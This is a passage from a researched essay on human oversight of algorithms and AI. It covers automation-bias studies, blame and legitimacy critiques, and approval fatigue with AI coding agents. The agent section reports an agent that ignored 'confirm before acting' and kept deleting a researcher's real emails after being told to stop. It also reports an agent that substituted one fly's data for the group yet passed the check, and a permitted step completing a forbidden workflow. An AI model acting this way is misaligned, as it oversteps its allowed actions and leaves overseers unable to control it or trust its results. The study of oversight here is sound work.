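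Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification either way. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

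| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. Another 2026 paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports a related effect in its title, which adds that it occurs "even when the advice is wrong". This would matter if it holds for reviewers at work, because an unsure reviewer should pass the case to someone else.

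The name "surrender" makes these figures sound worse than they are. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than any AI a company would sensibly use, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right on average, compared with 46% for people without it. By the same arithmetic, the two groups would have scored the same if the chatbot had been right only 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But the experiment does show that most people who had consulted a chatbot did not catch a confident, plausible error, even on a question they could have worked out with pencil and paper.

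However, the participants were users looking for help, and nobody had assigned them to check anything. The questions were also chosen to have a tempting wrong answer, and an AI's natural errors may be easier or harder to spot.

A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per question cut correct answers from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available. But people who consulted it followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). A minimum review time, of the kind the nuclear industry's rules might suggest for AI, may therefore be necessary but not enough.

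### Doctors who take advice from AI

Trials in medicine use people who know the subject. The results are more encouraging when doctors with AI are compared with doctors without it, but about the same as before when they are compared with AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several randomised trials. In one, Goh and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only the usual reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues showed doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they gave their own. Both orders improved diagnosis, but again the researchers could not show that doctor and AI together beat the AI alone.

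In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After seeing the answers of an AI system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, with links to its sources, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their errors and abandoned 23 correct answers.

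That is a clear success if the AI is there to check the doctor. The same counts can be turned round, with the doctor as the check on the AI:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors caught about a third of the AI's errors, but ended up wrong on about a tenth of the questions it had answered correctly. They made 128 errors with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have made 92. To make fewer errors than the AI, they needed to be more than seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they were only about three times as likely.

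Exam questions have one right answer and leave out what a doctor learns by examining a patient, so the comparison favours the AI. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

A trial in lung pathology had fewer harmful results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without AI, in a randomly assigned order. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%. Accuracy improved with AI in more cases than it worsened. It worsened in only 32 cases, and the pathologist clearly adopted the AI's error in just 12 of these.

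The pathologists might have got some of the other 108 cases wrong without the AI too, so those cases can't all be counted as errors they caught. The rate of harm was also low largely because the AI was seldom wrong. When an AI is this accurate, it is hard for a person to improve on it. A pathologist who caught half of the 120 errors would still lower overall accuracy if she rejected more than 60 (about 1.2%) of the 5,144 correct diagnoses.

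### Judges who overrule the score

Outside the laboratory, officials often ignore algorithms. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. According to Green and Chen, the score recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only to about 35% and then fell back. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

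An override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that addressed this question. At a first hearing, the judge must either release the defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. A scoring system produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases.

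The judge went against the recommendation in 24.5% of the 948 cases where it was shown, and decided differently from it in 30.1% of the 943 cases where it was hidden, so showing it changed few decisions. When the judge departed from a recommendation, it was usually to be more lenient. Of the recommendations shown, the judge rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for release.

Evaluating these decisions is difficult because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If the judge released equally many people in each group and fewer offended in one, the decisions in that group were better.

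Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not reduce the share of wrong decisions. They could estimate only a range for what would have happened if the court had followed the score automatically, but it was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed hearings and new violent crime. Following the score would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who would not have missed a hearing or committed a new violent crime. A large language model making the decisions also did worse than the judge.

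This is good evidence for keeping a human decision-maker, and unusually, it comes from real cases. It is weaker evidence for human review of an algorithm, because the judge did equally well without the algorithm. It also comes from a single county and concerns a simple score based on age and criminal history, whereas the judge could hear from the people in court. The measure also does not show how harmful it is to demand money from someone who would have come back anyway.

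### Which remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. They did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's second experiment, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect on how well human-AI combinations performed. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

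Chanda's study shows how an AI's citations can mislead doctors. A citation looks like independent evidence, even though the same AI chose it. When the doctors thought a source supported the AI's correct answer, they gave up their own wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, only 8 of 23 kept their own correct one, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so harder questions might account for some of the difference.

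The 2026 meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations and associates them with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with the other findings, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people trust it more will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

Making people decide first has better support. The reasoning is that somebody who sees the AI's answer first tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Green and Chen tested several arrangements with the same cases:

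| Average points | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Score shown, then the outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Person estimates first, then sees the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Estimating first worked best for both tasks. It also nearly removed the difference in how participants treated black and white defendants. Part of the benefit came from practice, since people's first estimates were better than those of participants who never saw a score. But the improvement was small, and the score alone still did better. Chanda's doctors also decided first, and the AI still did better than they did. The method also takes longer, because the reviewer does the whole job before seeing the machine's answer.

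Experiments with feedback gave contradictory results. In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback cancelled almost all the benefit of the score in bail decisions. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, while the other group rejected 20.0%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often.

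This is probably because the two kinds of feedback carried different information. A reasoning question has a right answer, so one mistake shows that the chatbot can't be trusted. A defendant with a 30% risk either offends or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that 30% was a bad estimate. Green and Chen's participants seem to have missed this, since they began guessing close to 0% or 100% after the first case. So feedback should help reviewers who check facts or sums more than those who check forecasts.

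Shaw and Nave could not separate the effect of feedback from that of the money. The incentives also improved people's own reasoning so much that the chatbot, which was wrong half the time, was no longer useful. People who received the incentives got 64% right without the chatbot and 63% with it.

Another idea is to plant known errors among the real cases, which could keep reviewers alert and measure what they miss. If an office adds 80 false decisions to our invented system's 20, its reviewer meets an error in roughly one case out of eleven instead of one in fifty, and her manager can count how many of the 80 she catches. Shaw and Nave's method was in effect a test with planted errors. It worked well as a measurement but did badly at keeping people alert. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who received no feedback went on following them. An employer who plants errors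 should presumably tell the reviewer afterwards which ones she missed.

Whether adding a second reviewer reduces errors depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. If our invented office hired another reviewer exactly as good as the first, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, and let either of them overturn a decision, they would correct about 13 of the 20 errors but wrongly change about 57 right decisions. That would leave 64 errors, far more than with no review. If both had to agree before anything changed, they would correct only 3 errors but wrongly change only 1 right decision, leaving about 18 errors, slightly fewer than with no review.

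In practice, two reviewers' mistakes are usually related, because both will be misled by the same misleading file. In Skitka's flight experiment, described earlier, adding a second person made no difference. The two reviewers should at least work without seeing each other's answers, and preferably with different information.

Teaching people about automation bias helped only partly in Skitka's experiment. Practice on cases with known answers looks more promising. Berger and colleagues examined trial-by-trial results from three experiments. People learned over time to side with a better AI, but only where something in the task showed them when the AI was likely to be right.

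The most radical remedy is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI proposed a complete answer and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between them, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues had more such experiments, and found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. Researchers did not choose at random which tasks to divide, so the tasks that divide easily may also be the ones where people and AI combine well.

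Writing may be a task where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In the 2024 analysis, combining the two produced a gain of 0.19 over the better of them on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, but a loss of 0.27 on choices between fixed options. The gain was too uncertain to rule out zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. A writer can keep one good paragraph of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest, while the reviewer in the benefits office can only let the decision stand or overturn it.

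## Critics on blame, legitimacy and power

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful to the organisation that employs her. Managers can blame her decision if the system does harm, and cite her presence to answer anyone who objects to the system beforehand. Some critics of the human in the loop worry more about these two uses than about her accuracy. Others ask who gets the job and how it affects the people who do it.

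### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes automated systems in which the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for accidents. She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, who may be years and miles apart. After an accident, though, the press and public look first at whoever was closest, so the operator gets a larger share of the blame than she had of the control.

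At Three Mile Island, the operators turned down the cooling because a gauge misled them. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A later Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that the control room's design had made the plant hard to manage. Even the President's Commission, which described failures throughout the system, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

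Elish slightly overstates how helpless the operators were. Two lights in the control room showed that the feedwater valves were closed, but she writes that nothing did. She also writes that the crew lacked the information or authority to correct the fault. They had the authority, but their lack of information is enough to support her argument.

Her best point about Air France 447 is that American standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, an autopilot that disconnects when its speed readings fail has worked correctly, so only the pilot can have failed. No certificate covers the handover between them. The aircraft's design also made it harder for the pilots to cooperate, because neither could feel what the other was doing with his control stick. Airbus had already begun to replace the speed probes on that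 model because of icing, but this aircraft still had the old type.

Elish herself gives a counterexample to the moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the *New York Times* reported a "Computer Mistake". The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form mainly just after a well-publicised accident.

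The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit that timing. *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), recounts that Boeing first blamed the pilots. The blame shifted only after long investigations found a design flaw in the automatic flight-control system and found that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials inadequate.

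### The death in Tempe

Elish's evidence is mostly press coverage, and she says she is not writing about legal liability. Her argument can be tested against the court case that followed an accident that happened while she was working on the article. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to watch the automation and brake if it failed. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that police might seek charges against Vasquez.

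The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in November 2019, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving, and had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's loose oversight of testing.

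The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 miles per hour, the car covered about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 60 metres, although at night she might have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did.

In March 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

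Crootof and her co-authors suggest that someone in the loop may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a view of the road and probably several seconds, so she had more control than Elish's definition implies. But Uber had given her the kind of job that Fitts's group had described in 1951 as about the worst possible for keeping anyone alert. Her sentence does not look harsh for a driver who was looking at her phone. The imbalance lies in convicting her but none of the people who had designed her job.

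Blaming Vasquez did little to protect the technology, so the other half of the metaphor fits her case badly. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Elish reports that Google's designers had already given up on cars that drive themselves but hand control to a person at difficult moments, because they could not find a reasonable way to manage the handover.

### Policies that expect too much of people

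Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, argues more broadly against laws that rely on a reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from the computer's advice, and others require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and can overrule it.

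Policies that require human oversight of government algorithms all assume that people can do this work. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. He therefore argues that the oversight mainly makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, and that it lets the agency and the vendor avoid answering for the harm.

A Wisconsin case shows how this happens. Eric Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores, partly because COMPAS was "merely one tool" and judges were free to reject its results. But that freedom does little to protect a defendant if the judge can't tell when the score is wrong. The court also required written warnings about the score's limits. Crootof and colleagues cite a later experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača in which such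 warnings had only limited effects.

Green also discusses facial recognition in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, with some justification, since detectives are supposed to treat a match as a lead and investigate further. But if every false match is blamed on a detective, the software will never be held responsible, however many errors it makes.

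There is some direct evidence that a person's presence makes a decision look more legitimate. In a study described by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, though the source of the data mattered much more. American agencies also have a legal reason to include a person in decisions. Teachers in Houston won a lawsuit because they couldn't find out how a formula had produced the scores that affected their jobs. Such cases are harder to bring if a person took part in the decision, whatever that person contributed.

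Green's first claim is too sweeping if it means that human review never helps, because the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial did better than the score alone. Michigan's unemployment agency provides a cruder example. It used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people never checked, and could start taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. An audit found that 93% of its fully automatic findings of fraud were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

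Cases were not randomly assigned to review, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reviewers. If it is, they prevented many false accusations. Yet the same figures support Green's second claim. Even with review, a system is a disgrace if 44 of every 100 accusations it makes are false. In settling a lawsuit over MIDAS, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That is better than no review, but it might also make a bad system easier to keep.

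Green would replace trust in the individual reviewer with two steps that an agency has to complete before it adopts an algorithm:

1. The agency justifies using an algorithm for this decision at all, and gives evidence that the human oversight it proposes will work.
2. The public reviews the justification through a democratic process and approves or rejects it.

In the invented benefits office, the reviewer raised the number of errors from 20 to 41. Under Green's scheme, the office would have to test her on cases with known answers before presenting her as a safeguard. It would discover the problem and have to improve the review, drop it or reconsider the system.

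The first step seems clearly right, since it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. The second is less certain to help, because a public meeting can approve a popular but inaccurate fraud detector, especially if few of the people it flags attend. The scheme also covers only governments, and the evidence goes out of date when the vendor updates the software or the caseload grows. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green told the *Financial Times* that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. A test with a generous schedule would be weak evidence of how they perform on a tight one.

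### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who disagree with one another about how far to trust machines, agree that lawmakers usually add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person should do. They attribute this to an old mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, such as the Fitts list, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that computers are fast and consistent while people are flexible, and expects a combination to be all three. It may instead be slow and inconsistent, with a person too rushed to use her judgement. The experiments on human-AI combinations support this warning, since on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone.

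They list nine jobs that a person in the loop may have:

| Role | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, fairly or as a scapegoat |
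| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

The list is useful because the roles require different powers. A scapegoat only has to be present, and someone who explains decisions only has to understand them, but someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result.

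Roles can also conflict. A rule that keeps drivers in automated lorries may save jobs but cause more accidents. Crootof and colleagues suspect that people often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors, which rules out the obvious alternative, improving the software. They want lawmakers to state the human's intended role, or to require the system's designers to do so. No company will willingly admit that the human is there to take the blame, so they suggest lighter regulation for companies that defend their description of the role well and penalties for those that refuse to give one or mislead.

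### Regulating the whole system

The larger proposal is to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. Crootof and colleagues take three American industries as models.

Federal railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of equipment that stops trains automatically must allow for an operator's limited memory and attention. They must warn her well before she has to act, and tell her what the automation is doing and why. They must also put urgent information in the centre of her view and use no more than seven colours in a display. Companies must log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so they can later compare these with what happens in service.

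The nuclear rules that followed Three Mile Island are more general. They require a control room that reflects current knowledge of human factors and leave the details to guidance that now runs to 563 pages. For medical devices, US Food and Drug Administration guidance recommends that manufacturers watch representative users perform critical tasks under realistic conditions before a device goes on sale.

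The railway rule on assumptions would be the easiest to copy. An employer might write that a recruiter can properly review 60 applications a day and will catch seven out of ten bad rankings. An inspector could check both figures a year later. Employers currently state only that a recruiter reviews the rankings, which gives an inspector no figures to check.

However, these models would need regular audits to work for hiring or credit. Wrongly rejected job applicants usually never learn of the mistake, whereas a train crash is hard to miss, so a log of hazards would stay almost empty unless somebody searched for errors. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their examples come from industries where failures can kill, that such costly regulation may not be worthwhile elsewhere, and that not all of the examples involve automation.

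### A person as a component

Anderson and Fort raise an ethical objection that could apply even to a well-designed system. They see two incompatible ideas in the phrase "human in the loop". In one, the person is a component that engineers should replace as soon as a machine does the work better; in the other, she is an overseer, and society should strengthen her relationship with the technology. Anyone who accepts both is trying to remove people from automated systems while developing an ethics of their place in them. Describing people by how far they are in or out of a machine also measures how dispensable they are.

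The objection is strongest for people with interchangeable jobs, such as those who label data for a few cents an item. But the supposed contradiction is weaker than it looks, because tracking a target and deciding whether to fire are different tasks, and an engineer can hand the first to a machine while still wanting a person to do the second. Calling someone a component describes her role in a system without judging her worth. The phrase also need not mean now what it meant in gunnery, where it originated.

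Anderson and Fort propose rating people from 1 to 3 on three aspects of their role in developing a technology. *Inclusion* runs from replaceable to unique, *guidance* from passive tester to designer, and *persistence* from a brief contribution to one that carries over into other projects. A leading developer might score 3-3-3. A safety driver who can only press a stop button scores 1-1-2 or 1-1-3.

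That driver could count as a human in command under the European expert group's terms, since she can shut the system down, but the low score describes her position better. However, the scale measures participation, so it cannot show whether oversight works. If Vasquez had helped design the software, she might have scored higher and still not watched the road.

### Who is in the loop, and when

Meme Styles, who runs Measure, a research and advocacy group in Austin, Texas, objects to relying on one person at all. In the interview *Bringing Communities into the Loop* (Styles and Rangel-Pacheco, 2026), she calls a single human in the loop "dangerous" because that person brings their own biases to decisions about a whole community and may never have experienced the harm the system does.

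Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, ask who is close enough to the harm to recognise it early, whose reports institutions believe, and when those people get a chance to change or stop the system. They argue that affected people often notice a problem first, but that institutions dismiss their reports as anecdote until the damage is widespread.

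MIDAS illustrates their point, although they don't discuss it. Thousands of people knew they had not committed fraud long before an audit calculated the error rate. Williams likewise knew he was not the man in the photograph. A reviewer has to work out such facts from a file.

Measure has tried the approach with the city of Austin. About 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026, where they learned which AI systems the city was using and discussed how it should govern them. They asked the city to give them a say before it adopts a policy, to treat their experience as evidence, and to make rules that last. Measure is also testing the approach with 13 community organisations. An AI system drafts a description of each group's problem, and the group checks the draft for stereotypes, omissions and invented facts before using it.

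Styles and colleagues report that the Austin meetings informed recommendations on city policy, but they give no evidence yet that residents caught harms that officials would have missed. They say the results from the 13 organisations are incomplete. Some harms are also hard to detect from one person's experience. A rejected borrower knows that she didn't get the loan, but only someone who can compare thousands of applications can tell whether the lender treats her neighbourhood worse than others. Residents also disagree, so somebody still has to decide whose account to accept.

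Jose Teran, one of the co-authors, writes that questioning becomes symbolic if it can't change a system's incentives, so there must be a defined way for community concerns to pause a system. A recommendation to a city council does not meet that requirement. Meetings also can't replace the review of individual cases, because 200 residents cannot decide whether one family should get its benefits. Meetings are better suited to deciding whether the city should use such a system at all, which is the decision that Green wants the public to approve.

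### What the role does to workers

Labour scholars look at the effect on the reviewer. Khan describes how software might replace more and more of a worker's judgement, reducing her skills and authority and eventually her pay. Suppose a hospital buys a program that assesses patients and has nurses confirm its assessments. If confirming takes less training than assessing, the hospital may later hire lower-paid staff to do it and still say truthfully that a human is in the loop. Sarah Fox and Samantha Shorey call such reassuring language about technology that degrades work "augmentation-washing".

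Evidence from aviation and process control gives good reason to expect skills to fade, but Khan gives no figures for the effect on pay. She also sees no clear evidence that AI is replacing jobs on a large scale. Unions nevertheless regard human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against possible job losses. Some bills protect specific tasks as well as jobs. An Illinois bill of 2026, for example, lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and decisions to discharge a patient.

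Such laws can set the interests of workers against those of the people they serve. Crootof and colleagues point out that saving doctors' jobs does not benefit patients if the doctors make the system's results worse. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale replies that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. That is a serious reason to accept some extra cost, but a poor reason to accept extra injuries. A nurses' union that believes its members also make patients safer should want somebody to measure whether they do.

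### Dignity, appeal and accountability

Human review may be worth having even if it makes decisions no more accurate. One defence is that a computer which decides someone's future from her data treats her as an object, whereas a person who considers her case shows respect. Some European lawyers describe human involvement as a fundamental right, and French law bans automated decisions in the courts. Critics such as the legal scholar Tal Zarsky think this view is outdated, and it does seem odd to say that an applicant gains dignity because a stranger she never meets has clicked a button to confirm the decision.

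Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version of the dignity argument more acceptable, in which the human matters because she can listen to the applicant's account, consider unusual circumstances and give reasons that the applicant can dispute. They suggest that this might justify a central role for a human judge in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. It would not justify a central role for a human in shooting down missiles, because missiles have no dignity to respect.

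This defence doesn't justify weak review. A reviewer with a minute for each case can't listen to anyone, and if she doesn't know why the computer refused a claim, any reason she gives is a guess. An official who had the time and authority to decide can properly be held accountable for the result, but one who had neither becomes what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge".

Appeals are the most practical way to provide what the defence requires, and they may also improve accuracy. In the benefits office example, the system made 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and 41 errors remained after the reviewer examined every claim. The result would be different if she reviewed only appeals. If all 20 errors were wrongful refusals, and 15 of those people appealed along with 45 whose claims were rightly refused, a reviewer of the same skill would correct 6 errors and add about 1, leaving about 15 in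 total.

She does better because claimants know their own circumstances, and those whom the system has wronged are more likely to complain. The result depends on the wronged complaining more often, and on people knowing they can appeal. Many of the people MIDAS accused never saw the questionnaire. An appeal also comes after the decision, which may be soon enough for someone refused a loan but is too late for someone who has already spent a night in a police cell.

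## AI agents and the limits of approving each step

A lender that wrongly refuses a loan can reverse the decision on appeal. But an AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and some of them can't be undone, such as sending a message or deleting a file that has no backup. Developers have therefore relied heavily on asking the user to approve each risky step in advance. This is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though an agent's user may face dozens or hundreds of such requests a day.

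### How an agent turns a goal into actions

An agent joins a language model to software that can act, such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service. The model reads the user's goal, writes a plan and chooses a first action. The software carries out that action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. This is a control loop in the engineering sense, and it runs without a person unless somebody designs it to stop for human input.

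A reliable approval step has to be built into the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, so that nothing happens until the user agrees. An agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

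Checking a chain of actions is harder than checking one answer, partly because small errors add up. If each of 40 steps goes right 99% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, the whole chain goes right only about 67% of the time. A harmless step can also complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the rule.

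Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
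| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Better review took about twice as long as a quick look, or 55 minutes instead of 27 for someone who answers 100 requests a day. Even with the best display, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe and they had nothing else to do.

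### The fly that stood in for the group

An AI agent's work can be wrong even when every step is permitted and the answer is right. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes such a case from a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary laboratory work in a way that scientists would accept.

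One task used video of fruit flies moving about while a small light went on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speed in each condition, and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file and passed because its figures fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer.

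The team found the problem only when they went back over the agent's steps. The agent had used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent all the others, instead of doing the calculation for each fly. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

In an invented example, five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 5, but with the next batch it might pick a fly that gives 8. It also discards the differences between the flies, which a scientist needs to judge how far to trust the average. Approving each step would probably not have helped, because reading a table, calculating an average and writing a file are each harmless.

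Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The user hands over discretion as well as labour, since the agent chooses the method. They describe three ways to oversee it, each of which they saw or discussed in the laboratory:

| Practice | Example from the laboratory | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing afterwards | Going back over the steps of the fly analysis | It comes late, and the records are long |
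| Monitoring during the work | Plotting a fly's left and right front legs, which should swing in opposite directions as it walks | A plot can look right when every label is one video frame out |
| Steering beforehand | Deciding how much of the method to put in the instructions | Too little leaves the method to the agent, and too much means the scientist has done the work |

The length of the records is a serious obstacle to auditing. In a test that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents answered a question about which presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A user could instead ask the agent to explain what it did, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

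According to Passi and Singh, oversight works only if people know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it does, can control how it works, and can intervene in time. The laboratory's scientists met these conditions in the fly case. They knew the accepted method, had the records, and could change the task and run it again before anyone relied on the result. Users need knowledge and observation to notice that an agent has gone wrong, but Passi and Singh complain that companies neglect both and mostly supply the means to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts.

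The case is good evidence that a check on the final answer can miss a bad method, but one laboratory cannot show how often this happens. The team was also more likely than most to find the fault, because its job was to test agents. It had time to go through their steps, which a scientist who uses an agent to save time may not have.

### Approval fatigue in the developers' own figures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The most detailed figures on it come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user answers far fewer requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify making this mode the default on most of its individual and team plans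 in August 2026.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, because most of the requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. It is more revealing that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

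Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode let through, so requiring every command to pass both checks would have stopped 943.

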